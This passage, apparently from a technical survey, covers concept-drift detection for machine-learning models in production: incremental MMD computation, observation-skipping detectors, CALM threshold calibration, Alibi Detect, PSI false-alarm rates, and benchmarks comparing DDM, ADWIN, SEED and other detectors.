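MMD²(p, q) = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)]

where X and X′ are independent draws from p, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from q. If the distributions differ, observations tend to resemble others from their own distribution more than those from the other one, and the result is positive.

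A detector estimates this from a reference set x₁, …, x_N and a window y₁, …, y_W:

Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) / (N(N−1)) + Σ_{i≠j} k(y_i, y_j) / (W(W−1)) − 2 Σ_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j) / (NW)

Computing all three sums from scratch takes on the order of N² operations. With 20,000 reference images and a window of 100, the sizes Cobb and colleagues used for the hospital scans, it takes about 202 million similarities. They avoid nearly all of this work by storing the sums between steps:

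1. The first sum involves only the reference set, so the detector computes it once, before deployment.
2. For the second sum, the detector subtracts the similarities between the oldest observation and the rest of the window, then adds those of the new observation.
3. For the third sum, it subtracts the oldest observation's stored total similarity to the reference set, then adds the new observation's total.

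Each new image now requires computing about 20,100 similarities (N + W), a ten-thousandth of the original number. The computation per observation falls from order N² to order N, and the statistic is exactly the same. The same idea speeds up the simulations that set the alarm threshold before deployment. With B simulated samples, their computation falls from order N²B to order N² + NB.

Earlier work had reached order N with the B-statistic, an estimate of the MMD that is faster to compute but noisier. Caching makes the extra noise unnecessary, but the better estimate made little difference when Cobb and colleagues compared the two on four synthetic changes, with 1,000 reference observations, a window of 25 and matched run times. The relative reductions in run time after a change differed by at most 0.002. An operator who already uses the B-statistic would therefore gain little power by switching.

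### Execution times in a benchmark

Theoretical orders of growth leave out the time taken by the model and the rest of the system. Cerqueira and colleagues measured the average execution time of the complete pipeline for 14 detectors on seven real datasets with simulated drift. Most detectors took about the same time, but ABCD, ABCD(X) and STUDD took longer. ABCD learns a compressed representation of the classifier's errors, and ABCD(X) does the same for the input features. STUDD monitors how well a second model imitates the first. Because the times include the classifier, they do not show how much the faster detectors differ in speed.

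The extra computing time did not improve detection overall. When the features suddenly changed places, ABCD(X) scored an F1 of 0.98, against 0.61 for SEED, one of the faster detectors that monitor errors. When one class suddenly took another's label, ABCD(X) scored 0 and SEED 0.37. But ABCD(X) and STUDD do not need true labels, and paying a pathologist to provide them can easily cost more than the extra computation.

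### Skipping observations before a change

When each observation costs money, as with a pathologist's label or a query to a language-model service priced by the token, the operator can save more by making fewer observations. Changes are rare, so most of the money is spent before one occurs. The simplest approach is to skip observations at random, but this also skips them when a change looks likely.

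*Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) proposes skipping observations only while the evidence for a change is low. Its detector, DE-CuSum, works like CUSUM while its sum is at or above zero. When the sum falls below zero, DE-CuSum stops observing instead of resetting the sum, and adds a fixed amount μ per skipped observation until the sum is back at zero. The designer can limit the length of a pause by limiting how far below zero the sum may fall.

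In the error-rate example, a correct prediction lowers the sum by 0.054. If the sum was at zero and μ is 0.02, the detector skips the next three predictions. With this μ, it uses labels for about half of all predictions over a long period without a change. A smaller μ gives longer pauses. The table shows approximate mean delays, including skipped predictions, for a rise from 5% to 10%, with thresholds set for a run time of 10,000 predictions.

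| Share of predictions labelled before the change | DE-CuSum | Random skipping |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 200 |
| 50% | 230 | 340 |
| 25% | 310 | 550 |
| 10% | 610 | 1,000 |

Halving the number of labels lengthens the delay by about 15%, but cutting them by 90% roughly triples it. The delay grows because the sum often falls below zero several times soon after a change, and each fall causes another pause in labelling. Once the sum has risen well above zero, the detector labels every prediction. The total length of these pauses hardly depends on the alarm threshold, so it becomes small relative to the whole delay as the required run time grows. This is why Banerjee and Veeravalli can prove that DE-CuSum is asymptotically optimal for any fixed share of observations. With a very small share, however, the theorem describes the actual delay well only if false alarms are extremely rare.

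The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) describes a Bayesian detector that tracks the probability that the change has already happened. It skips observations while this probability is below a lower threshold and raises an alarm when it exceeds an upper one. The probability rises slowly during a pause, because a change could have come in the meantime. In simulations with normally distributed data and moderate false-alarm probabilities, the detector reduced the number of observations by more than 50%, and its delay stayed within 10% of that of a version that observes everything. According to *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (2011), a designer can in practice set the two thresholds separately, using the lower one to limit observations and the upper one to limit false alarms.

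An operator may also be able to choose between cheap and expensive observations, such as a second model's estimate of whether a prediction is wrong and a pathologist's label. *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (2025) gives an algorithm that limits how often the detector uses each source before the change. Its detection delay is at most a constant longer than if it always used the best source. This bound requires every source to be able to reveal the change, and a second model's estimates may not. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (2026) extends the approach to unknown post-change distributions.

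## Experiments on setting the alarm threshold

A guaranteed run time can be far shorter than the actual one, as it was for CUSUM in the error-rate example. To bring the actual run time close to the target, a designer can simulate many streams without a change and pick the threshold that produces alarms at the desired rate. Researchers can check the result by experiment because they control whether a change occurs, so they can measure the run time on unchanged data and the delay on changed data.

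Cobb and colleagues did this for detectors that compare a sliding window with a reference set. Their method corrects two faults in simpler simulations.

### Reused data and overlapping windows

To simulate a stream without a change, a designer needs new data from the old distribution, but usually has only the reference set. If the designer draws the simulated observations at random from that set, each one has an exact copy in the reference data it is compared with. A copy has the highest possible similarity, so the measured distance is smaller than it would be for new data. The resulting threshold is too low, and the detector raises false alarms too often.

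Cobb and colleagues measured this bias with 1,000 reference points from a normal distribution and a window of 25. In one dimension, the simulated distances closely matched those of new data. The match worsened as the number of dimensions grew, especially for the MMD. In high dimensions, few pairs of different points are similar, so an exact copy stands out more.

Overlapping windows cause the opposite error because successive tests share most of their data. In the colour-intensity example, where a single test has a false-positive rate of 5%, the second test has only about a 2.4% chance of a false alarm if the first did not raise one. A user who expects a false alarm every 20 tests would wait at least 40 tests on average.

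Two earlier methods for the same problem handled these faults only in part. The B-statistic estimate of the MMD has a threshold formula that becomes exact only as the threshold grows. LSDD-Inc uses a different distance, the least-squares density difference (LSDD), the integral of the squared difference between the two densities. Its designers simulated the threshold with reference samples as small as the window, which makes shared points rare but the distances noisier than they are when the detector is in use. They also did not correct for overlapping windows. According to Cobb and colleagues, actual run times were often orders of magnitude longer than requested as a result.

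### A separate threshold for each of the first W tests

The method of Cobb and colleagues, which they call CALM, takes a reference set of N points, a window length W and a desired run time μ:

1. Split the reference set at random into a simulated stream of 2W − 1 points and a smaller reference set with the rest. Repeat this B times.
2. In each simulated stream, compute the distance between the first W points and the smaller reference set. Set the first threshold so that a share 1/μ of the streams exceed it.
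3. Discard the streams that exceeded the threshold. Move the window forward by one point in the others, and set the next threshold so that a share 1/μ of these exceed it.
4. Continue until there are W thresholds, and use the last one for all later tests.

The split removes the reuse bias, because no simulated stream shares points with the reference set it is compared with. Discarding streams that have already raised an alarm corrects for the overlap. A detector in use reaches its tenth test only if the first nine raised no alarm, so the tenth threshold must come from simulated streams that also raised no alarm in their first nine tests.

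With N = 1,000 and W = 25, each split gives a stream of 49 points and a reference set of 951. If B = 25,000 and μ = 128, about 195 streams exceed the first threshold and about 20,500 remain after the last, so the simulation keeps most of its data throughout.

The idea of conditioning on earlier tests is older. *Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters* (2013) describes a detector for normally distributed data whose thresholds keep the false-alarm probability constant over time. Cobb and colleagues credit a 2008 method with simulating streams that have not yet raised an alarm, but that method required drawing new data from the old distribution. They made the approach work with a finite reference set and a fixed window.

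They argue that W thresholds are enough because, from the Wth test on, the oldest point in every window has passed W − 1 tests, the next oldest W − 2, and so on. This is a close approximation, but tests on still earlier windows also affect the distribution slightly, because those windows shared points with windows that contain current points.

The detector can also start testing at the first live observation instead of waiting for a full window. It fills the window with reference points that are not in its smaller reference set, and draws new ones if those points would cause an alarm.

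### Results for four synthetic changes

Cobb and colleagues tested the thresholds on two kinds of unchanged data and four changes:

- **Mean:** all 20 means of a normal distribution rise from 0 to 0.3, with standard deviations of 1.
- **Variance:** ten of the 20 variances double.
- **Diamond:** points spread evenly over a square become spread evenly over a diamond.
- **Hollow:** the middle quarter of the square's area becomes empty.

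The experiments used requested run times of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 observations. Each setting had 100 configurations of the detector, each with a new reference set, and 500 runs per configuration, for 50,000 runs per setting. The change came just after the first window had filled, so the detector started with a window of data from before the change.

The table gives averages over the four requested run times. The error is the gap between the measured and requested run times, as a fraction of the requested run time. The last four columns show the relative reduction, which is the fraction by which a change shortens the time to an alarm.

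| Detector | Error, normal data | Error, square | Mean | Variance | Diamond | Hollow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-statistic | 25.3% | 20.1% | 95.1% | 91.0% | 90.3% | 56.2% |
| MMD with CALM | 1.0% | 1.0% | 95.1% | 90.9% | 90.3% | 56.0% |
| LSDD-Inc | 20.2% | 18.7% | 93.6% | 86.6% | 88.8% | 52.2% |
| LSDD with CALM | 1.0% | 1.4% | 95.0% | 92.1% | 93.3% | 70.0% |

On the square, the B-statistic's run time was about 30% too long when the requested run time was 128 and about 30% too short when it was 1,024, so an operator could not correct it with a fixed factor. It also produced too few short runs and too many long ones compared with the memoryless ideal, a geometric distribution with the same mean. CALM's runs closely followed this ideal, apart from a handful of the most extreme.

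To compare power fairly, Cobb and colleagues reconfigured the CALM detectors to the run times that the older detectors had actually achieved. For the MMD, accurate thresholds made no noticeable difference to power. The gain in power for the LSDD is harder to interpret, because the original LSDD-Inc was left with far less reference data than the CALM version. It had run so long without false alarms that the experiments could not finish, so they cut the reference set it used to the size of the window, which reduced its error to about 20%.

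A well-calibrated detector can still be slow to detect a change if its statistic is not sensitive to that change. When the middle of the square emptied, the MMD detector's delay was 44% of its run time before the change, so it raised alarms only a little more than twice as fast after the change as before it.

The 1% error applies to an average over many configurations, but an operator usually configures a detector only once. With 25,000 simulated streams and a requested run time of 1,024, only about 24 streams exceed the first threshold, and slightly fewer exceed the last. A threshold based on so few extreme values can easily give a false-alarm rate 20% too high or too low. These errors largely cancel out over 100 configurations, but a single detector keeps its error for as long as it runs. More simulations reduce this error but can't correct for an unrepresentative reference set.

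### Tissue images from a new hospital

Cobb and colleagues repeated the test on the tissue images from the first section. Images from the three training hospitals represented normal data, and images from a fourth hospital represented the change. They trained an autoencoder on half of 20,000 stored images and used the other half as the detector's reference data. The autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each image to 32 numbers, from which it can approximately reconstruct the image. Using separate images matters because an autoencoder may represent its own training images differently from new ones, and the detector could wrongly register that difference as a change.

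The experiment used the MMD, which needs no labels, with a window of 100 images, 100,000 simulated streams and a requested run time of 5,000 images. Over 150 configurations with 100 runs each, the mean run time without a change was 4,949 images, which is 1.0% below the requested value, a difference small enough to be chance. After a switch to the new hospital, the mean delay was 52.8 images, so the detector typically raised an alarm when about half of its window came from the new hospital.

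The change was abrupt and complete, which makes it easier to detect than a gradual replacement of scanners. The calibration also assumes that the images are independent. If a laboratory processes many images from one slide in a row, false alarms could be much more frequent than one per 5,000 images, unless the simulation keeps images from the same slide together.

### Simulated thresholds for other detectors

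The same approach works for a monitor of labelled predictions. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) describes a CUSUM that detects when a model's stated probabilities no longer match how often events occur. The monitor simulates normal outcomes from those probabilities, so it needs no reference set. If the model gives an image a 70% chance of showing a vehicle, the simulation draws "vehicle" 70% of the time. At each step the monitor simulates 5,000 outcomes, adds their evidence to sums that have not yet exceeded a limit, and sets the new limit so that 0.5% of the sums exceed it.

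This should give a run time of 200 steps. In eight settings without a change, Franck and colleagues measured mean run times between 205 and 234. They attribute the excess to the outcomes being discrete. When a sum can take only certain values, there may be no limit with exactly the desired probability. After changes such as a doubling of an event's odds, the mean delay was between 14 and 43 steps.

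A constant threshold can also be accurate when designers can generate unlimited normal data. *gridcp* (2026) describes a Python library that sets the thresholds of CUSUM detectors by simulation. On 100,000 new streams without a change, the average time to a false alarm closely matched targets of 10, 100 and 1,000 observations.

Simulation can also be used to control other measures of false alarms. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) sets a cut-off that limits the chance of any false alarm within 7 or 14 days to 10% or 20%. In simulations, the cut-off was about the same whether the detector had 30, 60 or 100 days of normal data before monitoring began, so a user may not have to wait long to start.

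Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, apply simulation to the betting detectors described earlier. A gambler's wealth reaches 20 coins with a probability of at most 5% without a change, but the actual probability is often much lower, so the threshold is higher than necessary. They simulate B streams of a fixed length and record the highest wealth in each. For a false-alarm probability of at most α, the new threshold is the kth smallest of these maxima, where

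k = ⌈(1 − α)(B + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With α = 5% and B = 999, this is the 950th. The proof uses only ranks. If nothing changes, the highest wealth on the live stream is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places among all the maxima, so it has at most a 5% chance of being in the top 50.

However, the guarantee covers only the simulated period, whereas the threshold of 20 coins is valid forever. The proof also requires separate normal streams, and repeated random splits of one reference set do not strictly qualify because they share data. Conformal martingales avoid this problem because their bets depend only on ranks, which are uniform when there is no change. A computer can therefore simulate as many streams as needed from random numbers.

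### Thresholds in the Alibi Detect library

Seldon, where Cobb worked, included the method in its Python library Alibi Detect. The user enters an expected run time instead of a significance level. The library's code for the MMD detector follows the published algorithm, including the step that discards simulated streams after they exceed a threshold.

The detector simulates 1,000 streams by default, compared with 25,000 in the main experiment. *Seldon's Online Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, the detector's documentation, recommends a number of streams at least ten times the requested run time. This minimum is low, because only about ten streams would then exceed each threshold, leaving an uncertainty of roughly 30% in the false-alarm rate.

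The default number of simulations is easy to overlook. Seldon's tutorial *Online drift detection for Camelyon17 medical imaging dataset*, based on the hospital experiment, defines a value of 50,000 but never passes it to the detector, which therefore uses the default of 1,000. With the requested run time of 150, only about seven of the 1,000 simulated streams exceed the first threshold. The tutorial then checks the run time with 15 runs, too few to detect an error of 25%.

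Alibi Detect's *Online Drift Detection on the Wine Quality Dataset* is a smaller example that gives a better check. It uses chemical measurements of white wine as normal data and of red wine as changed data. The requested run time was 50, and each test was run 250 times. On white wine, the average run time was 48.5 for the MMD and 51.6 for the LSDD, both within the expected sampling error of about 3. After the switch to red wine, the averages fell to 6.0 and 4.3. The tutorial recommends a reference set about ten times as large as the requested run time, so an operator who wants one false alarm per 100,000 observations would need about a million stored examples.

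The library also has detectors that test each feature separately. One uses the Cramér–von Mises test, which compares the cumulative distributions of two samples. The other uses Fisher's exact test for 0/1 data, such as a record of right and wrong predictions. For a requested run time μ and d features, the detector sets each feature's false-alarm probability per test to

β = 1 − (1 − 1/μ)^(1/d)

This gives the requested run time only if the features are independent. With μ = 1,000 and 14 features, β is about 1 in 14,000. If all 14 features were copies of each other, they would raise their false alarms together, and the run time would be 14,000. Seldon's *Online Cramér-von Mises* states that the requested run time remains a lower limit when features are dependent. Such a detector is therefore safe against excess false alarms but can be much slower to detect change than the user intended. The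 multivariate MMD detector avoids this problem because it computes a single statistic for all features.

For 0/1 data, the library's test statistic takes few distinct values, so a threshold may not match the requested false-alarm rate exactly. According to Seldon's *Online Fisher's Exact Test*, the detector slightly smooths the statistic over time so that it takes more distinct values and a threshold can come closer to that rate.

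The Alibi Detect library is still available. Its download page, Seldon's *Alibi Detect*, lists version 0.13.0 from December 2025, which includes the online MMD and LSDD detectors. In January 2024 Seldon replaced the library's open-source licence with the more restrictive Business Source License, and production use now requires a paid or otherwise agreed licence. The detectors' inclusion in the library does not mean that operators use them. Seldon's commercial platform supported only offline detectors, which test data in batches, according to *Data Drift Detection*, part of the platform's documentation.

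### False alarms over 30 simulated days

Many operators test daily batches against a fixed threshold that they have not calibrated for their batch size. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated this practice with the Adult Income dataset, about 30,000 census records with 14 features. Each simulation lasted 30 days without a change and was repeated with five random seeds. The five detectors were:

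- the population stability index (PSI), a measure common in credit scoring, with an alarm above 0.2;
- the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions;
- the MMD and the LSDD, each with a 5% significance level;
- adversarial validation, which trains a classifier to tell new records from reference records and raises an alarm if its AUC is at least 0.6.

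The table gives the mean number of days with a false alarm, out of 30.

| Records per day | PSI | KS | MMD | LSDD | Adversarial validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The PSI raised a false alarm every day with batches of 50, and almost none with batches of 250 or more. Its formula explains why. The detector divides a feature's values into groups, ten in this study, and compares each group's share p_i in the reference data with its share q_i in the new batch:

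PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) log(q_i / p_i)

If each group holds 10% of the reference data, a batch of 50 records should have five per group. By chance, though, one group may have one record and another nine. These two groups alone contribute 0.18, almost enough for an alarm. In a batch of 200, counts of 12 and 28 instead of 20 are equally unlikely, but they contribute only 0.03.

Without a change, the average PSI of a feature with ten equal groups is roughly 9 divided by the batch size, or 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for 200. With 50 records, a single feature exceeds 0.2 about 35% of the time, so at least one of 14 independent features exceeds it almost every day. With 100 records, the same calculation gives false alarms on only about 22% of days, far fewer than Singh observed. Skewed features are a likely reason for the difference. For example, many people in the data have no capital gains, so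 that feature can't be split into ten equal groups, and rare groups are often empty in a small batch. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) notes that an empty group makes the PSI infinite, and that the right threshold falls as the sample size grows and rises with the number of groups.

A fixed threshold of 0.2 therefore gives different false-alarm rates at different batch sizes. By the same approximation, limiting a monitor of 14 independent features to one false alarm in 30 days requires a threshold of about 0.5 for batches of 50 records and about 0.13 for batches of 200. In this idealised case, a threshold of 0.2 is higher than necessary for batches of 200 and delays detection.

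Singh also simulated a rise in age that developed over ten days, with 200 records per day. For a final rise of 20 years, the KS test raised an alarm on 90% of the days in the drift period, the PSI on 84%, the LSDD on 74% and adversarial validation on 46%. For a rise of five years, the PSI raised an alarm on 40% of the days and the KS test on 30%, but the PSI also had more false alarms. The MMD never detected the change, whatever its size. Singh attributes this to the MMD's default similarity function. Singh mentions no rescaling in the description of the data preparation, so features with large values may have masked the change in age.

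The results for the other detectors should be read with more caution than those for the PSI. Singh reports that a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, greatly reduced false alarms, but in the detailed results the corrected and uncorrected figures are identical for all three detectors at every batch size. Singh also wrongly gives the corrected level as 0.007, when 0.05/14 is about 0.0036. The study therefore provides no evidence of the correction's effect.

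The false-alarm counts are also too low for the stated settings. Over all batch sizes and seeds, the MMD test raised nine false alarms in 1,500 simulated days, while a test with a 5% false-positive rate should raise about 75. The KS test raised 11 in 1,500 days, while 14 independent tests at 5% would produce a false alarm on about half of all days. An undocumented correction in both sets of runs could explain part of this gap.

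Singh drew the daily batches from the same data as the reference set, a reuse that CALM avoids. This makes batches look more like the reference data than new records would. But the overlap was probably too small to explain the missing alarms. The MMD used 2,000 reference records, and a batch of 200 drawn from 30,000 would include only about 13 of them.

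## Benchmarks that compare common drift detectors

Software libraries for data streams offer a dozen or more detectors that monitor a model's predictions, coded as 1 for wrong and 0 for correct. Few of these detectors let the user specify an expected run time before a false alarm. Instead, the user sets a sensitivity parameter, whose effect on false alarms depends on the model's error rate and on how long the stream has been running. Researchers who compare these detectors must therefore also choose their settings.

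### How the usual detectors work

DDM compares the error rate since the last detected change with its lowest earlier value. After i predictions with error rate p_i, the standard deviation of that rate is s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i). DDM stores p_min and s_min, the values from the moment when p_i + s_i was lowest. In the original version, by Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, it gives a warning at two standard deviations and raises an alarm at three:

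p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3 · s_min

After 1,000 predictions with an error rate of 5%, DDM's alarm level is about 7.1%. If the error rate then rises to 10%, DDM needs about 400 more predictions to raise an alarm. If the first 30 predictions in a stream contain no errors, p_min and s_min are both zero, so the next error triggers an alarm even if the error rate has not changed. At an error rate of 5%, this happens in 21% of runs.

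EDDM, a variant of DDM, monitors the number of predictions between successive errors. It adds two standard deviations to the mean distance and raises an alarm when the sum falls below 90% of its highest earlier value (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026, *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*). Khan and Sadaoui warn that noise easily triggers it. At a constant error rate, an estimate of this sum from 30 errors has a standard error of about 20%, so a 10% fall from the highest value is almost certain to occur by chance.

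Page–Hinkley adds up how far each new value lies above the running mean, after subtracting a small slack, and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold. In CapyMOA, a Python library for data streams, the default slack is 0.005 and the default threshold is 50. The library's version also multiplies the old sum by a forgetting factor, 0.9999 by default, before each addition. A rise in error rate from 5% to 10% adds at most 0.045 per prediction on average, so an alarm takes at least about 1,100 predictions.

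ADWIN tries many ways to split its window of recent errors, and drops the older part if the two averages differ by more than a bound that chance would rarely exceed. The simplest bound, for parts of n₀ and n₁ predictions with n in total, is

ε = √( (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(4n/δ) / 2 )

where δ is the sensitivity parameter. With δ = 0.002 and parts of equal length, each part needs nearly 7,000 predictions before a difference between 5% and 10% exceeds the bound. Common software uses a tighter bound that takes account of the low variance of rare errors, and needs about 1,400.

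SEED also compares an older and a newer part of its window, but it splits the window only at boundaries between blocks of, for example, 32 predictions. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), a survey of such detectors, explains that SEED corrects its bound for the number of comparisons.

STEPD uses a standard test for equal proportions to compare the model's accuracy on the last W predictions with its accuracy on all earlier predictions since the last alarm. If the model made 50 errors in 1,000 earlier predictions and W is 100, a significance level of 0.003 means that it takes 13 errors in the window to raise an alarm. By the earlier calculation for a window of 100, this happens about once per 12,000 predictions when nothing has changed, a rate that a user could not work out from the significance level alone.

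### Injected changes in real data

Older comparisons relied mainly on synthetic streams, because their change points are known. In *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022) used three synthetic datasets and two real ones with documented changes, and processed each stream in batches. When a synthetic change was abrupt, ADWIN always raised an alarm in the first changed batch and never before it. When the change was spread over 10,000 or 20,000 observations, the false-positive rate of detectors that monitor errors rose to as much as 100%. Some of these alarms may have been early detections, because the software that generated the data normally centres a gradual change on the chosen change point, so a long change begins well before that point.

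On real records of flight delays, the best version of ADWIN detected the start of weekend traffic on time but also raised a false alarm on one of the two normal days. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues conclude that the detectors are not fully reliable as alarm systems. Two normal batches per stream are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, but the contrast between synthetic and real data suggests that success on synthetic data is weak evidence of success on real data.

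Cerqueira and colleagues combined real data with known change points. They took seven datasets, including electricity prices and gas-sensor readings, and introduced one change per stream at a random point between 50% and 80% of its length. There were four kinds of change:

- **Feature filtering:** observations disappear if one chosen feature exceeds its earlier median.
- **Feature permutation:** the features swap places in a fixed random order.
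- **Class prior:** a random share of the observations from one class disappears.
- **Label swap:** one class takes the label of another.

Each change had an abrupt and a gradual version, with 50 trials per dataset. The learner was a Hoeffding tree that kept learning throughout. Cerqueira and colleagues chose a detector's settings for each dataset by trying 30 random combinations on the other six and keeping the one with the highest F1, so that no detector was tuned to the data used to test it.

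The benchmark shuffles each dataset before adding a change, because real data may already contain drift at unknown times, and an alarm for that drift would wrongly count as false. Shuffling spreads any existing drift evenly over the stream, but it also removes seasons, daily cycles and the similarity of neighbouring observations. In the electricity data, a record from a winter evening may then follow one from a summer morning. These patterns can cause false alarms in a deployed system, so the benchmark probably makes the detectors look more reliable than they would be on the original streams.

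The table gives the average F1 after abrupt changes for six of the 14 detectors. GMA monitors a moving average of the errors.

| Detector | Feature filtering | Feature permutation | Class prior | Label swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| STEPD | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| ADWIN | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| DDM | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| GMA | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
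| Page–Hinkley | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

A detector that raises an alarm after every observation provides a baseline. The acceptance windows for abrupt changes were between 500 and 2,500 observations long, or about 5.5% of a stream on average. If alarms count over the whole stream, this constant alarm has a recall of 1, a precision of about 0.055 and an F1 of about 0.10. GMA had a recall of 0.97 to 1.0 after abrupt changes but a precision of 0.05 to 0.08, so it was hardly more informative than the constant alarm. Page–Hinkley did worse than the constant alarm on all four changes.

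The constant alarm also shows a problem with tuning for F1. If a detector misses most changes at its stricter settings, its highest F1 may come from a setting that raises alarms almost constantly. This may have happened to RDDM, a version of DDM that discards old data. After gradual changes, its recall was at least 0.99 and its precision at most 0.08. GMA had the best average rank for gradual feature filtering, even though its precision was only 0.07.

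SEED performed best overall, but it was still far from reliable. Its recall was 0.93 for abrupt feature permutation but 0.29 for feature filtering, a change that may barely affect the model's errors. For gradual label swaps, its recall was 0.59 and its precision 0.23, so about three in four alarms were false. SEED also did well without tuning, whereas much of STEPD's high rank came from tuning. Among the more accurate detectors, ABCD had the fewest false alarms.

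### Default settings and one fixed learner

Iovine and colleagues instead benchmarked ten detectors at their default settings, which many users keep, on 16 datasets. Some datasets were synthetic, and others came from INSECTS, a collection of real insect sensor recordings in which the changes are documented.

Iovine and colleagues also designed a simple learner, because a detector's score can depend heavily on the model whose errors it monitors. The learner divides the input space into a grid and predicts the most common label among recent observations in the same cell. It keeps only the last W observations, so W observations after an abrupt change it has discarded all the old data. They therefore used W as the length of the acceptance window. They tested nine configurations of the learner, with different values of W and different grids.

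Only the first alarm within a window counts as a detection. Later alarms in the same window carry no penalty, and any alarm outside the windows counts as false. The composite score is the product introduced earlier, which combines detections, correct alarms and speed.

Very different detectors can get the same composite score. Suppose one detects 90% of changes after a fifth of the window on average, but half of its alarms are false. Its score is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Another detects 60% of changes after a third of the window on average, and 10% of its alarms are false. Its score is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.67, also 0.36. A hospital that must investigate every alarm would probably prefer the second, while an operator who can easily retrain the model might prefer the first.

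The results show this trade-off, and no detector was best on every measure. ADWIN found the largest share of changes and was among the fastest, along with CUSUM, HDDM (which compares averages using a Hoeffding bound) and SEED. But ADWIN, SEED and RDDM were prone to false alarms. Page–Hinkley and DDM were slow but raised few false alarms, which gave them competitive composite scores. SEED's scores were among the least sensitive to the learner's configuration, while DDM's varied more. As in the benchmark with injected changes, gradual changes were generally harder to detect than abrupt ones.

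Using default settings makes the test realistic but limits what it can show about the methods. A detector with strict defaults will tend to detect changes slowly and raise few false alarms, while a different threshold could make the same detector faster but increase its false alarms.

### Detectors set to zero false alarms

*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) came closer to comparing detectors at equal false-alarm rates. Oda used an online logistic model as the learner and generated ten streams, from different random seeds, for each of four families. Each stream had 20,000 observations, and any change came after the first 10,000. In the SEA family, a numerical boundary between the classes moves, and in the STAGGER family, the classification rule changes. In the third family, only the inputs change, and in the fourth, nothing changes.

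Oda first ran the detectors at default settings, then looked for settings at which they raised no false alarms on a separate set of unchanged streams.

| Detector | Runs with false alarms at default settings | Result of requiring zero false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| DDM | 65% | No such setting in the range tested |
| EDDM | 100% | No such setting in the range tested |
| ADWIN | 18% | Missed 60% of SEA changes |
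| Page–Hinkley | 13% | Missed every SEA change |

At its default setting, DDM raised false alarms in 80% of runs on the unchanged streams. In their original paper, Gama and colleagues took the absence of alarms on a set of census records as evidence that DDM resists false alarms, but one dataset in one order was too little evidence for that. DDM's weakness at the start of a stream may help explain why stricter settings did not solve the problem. If early predictions contain no errors, s_min is zero, so multiplying it by a larger number does not raise the alarm threshold.

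Oda also wrote a new implementation of WATCH, the betting method that adapts to mild changes in the inputs. It detected sharp changes very quickly, with delays of 34 to 51 observations on STAGGER. However, at the setting chosen for zero false alarms, it missed three of five SEA changes. The calibration also failed to carry over to new data. On two of five new streams that contained no change, WATCH raised false alarms at every threshold Oda tried, up to 10,000. Oda attributes these false alarms to unstable estimates of the weights. These results may not hold for the original code.

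Oda's own monitor had the best results. It trains one classifier to distinguish recent data from reference data using only the inputs, and another using both inputs and labels. If the second classifier does better, the relation between input and label has probably changed. The monitor had no false alarms, detected every change and identified its type, with delays of 500 to 1,650 observations. But Oda designed both the monitor and the streams, and with only ten streams per family, the results could be partly due to chance. From the 40 runs, none of which had a false alarm, Oda calculates an upper limit of about 9% on the probability of a false alarm in a run. For the ten unchanged streams alone, the same calculation gives 31%.

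Knowing the type of change can save labels. Retraining after an alarm raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 91.7% on SEA and from 60.4% to 86.2% on STAGGER. On streams where only the inputs had changed, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. The detectors that monitor errors raised alarms on these streams even with settings chosen for zero false alarms, so an operator who retrains after every alarm would have used those labels.

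### Late labels

Most of these experiments supply the correct label immediately after each prediction. Oda also tested the new monitor with labels that arrived 1,000 or 2,000 observations late. The time it took to detect a change in the relation between input and label rose from 1,300 observations to 2,300 and 3,300, an increase exactly equal to the label delay. The monitor still raised no false alarms, and it took no longer to detect changes in the inputs, because that part of it needs no labels.

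Label delay also adds to the detection time of a detector that monitors only errors, because the detector cannot register a change until the first label affected by the change arrives. Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that the immediate labels in their benchmark are a simplification. Their acceptance window for abrupt changes was 500 or 1,500 observations in three of the seven datasets. If labels came 2,000 observations late, no detector that monitors errors could find an abrupt change in time on those three. The rankings are therefore of little use for applications such as the hospital's, where a detector that needs no labels may be the only one that can respond in time.

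### Why the rankings disagree

Page–Hinkley was among the worst detectors in the first 2026 benchmark but competitive in the second. In Oda's tests, it missed only 5% of changes at its default setting, but it missed every SEA change when it was required to avoid false alarms. Differences in settings, scores, acceptance windows and learners can explain much of this variation.

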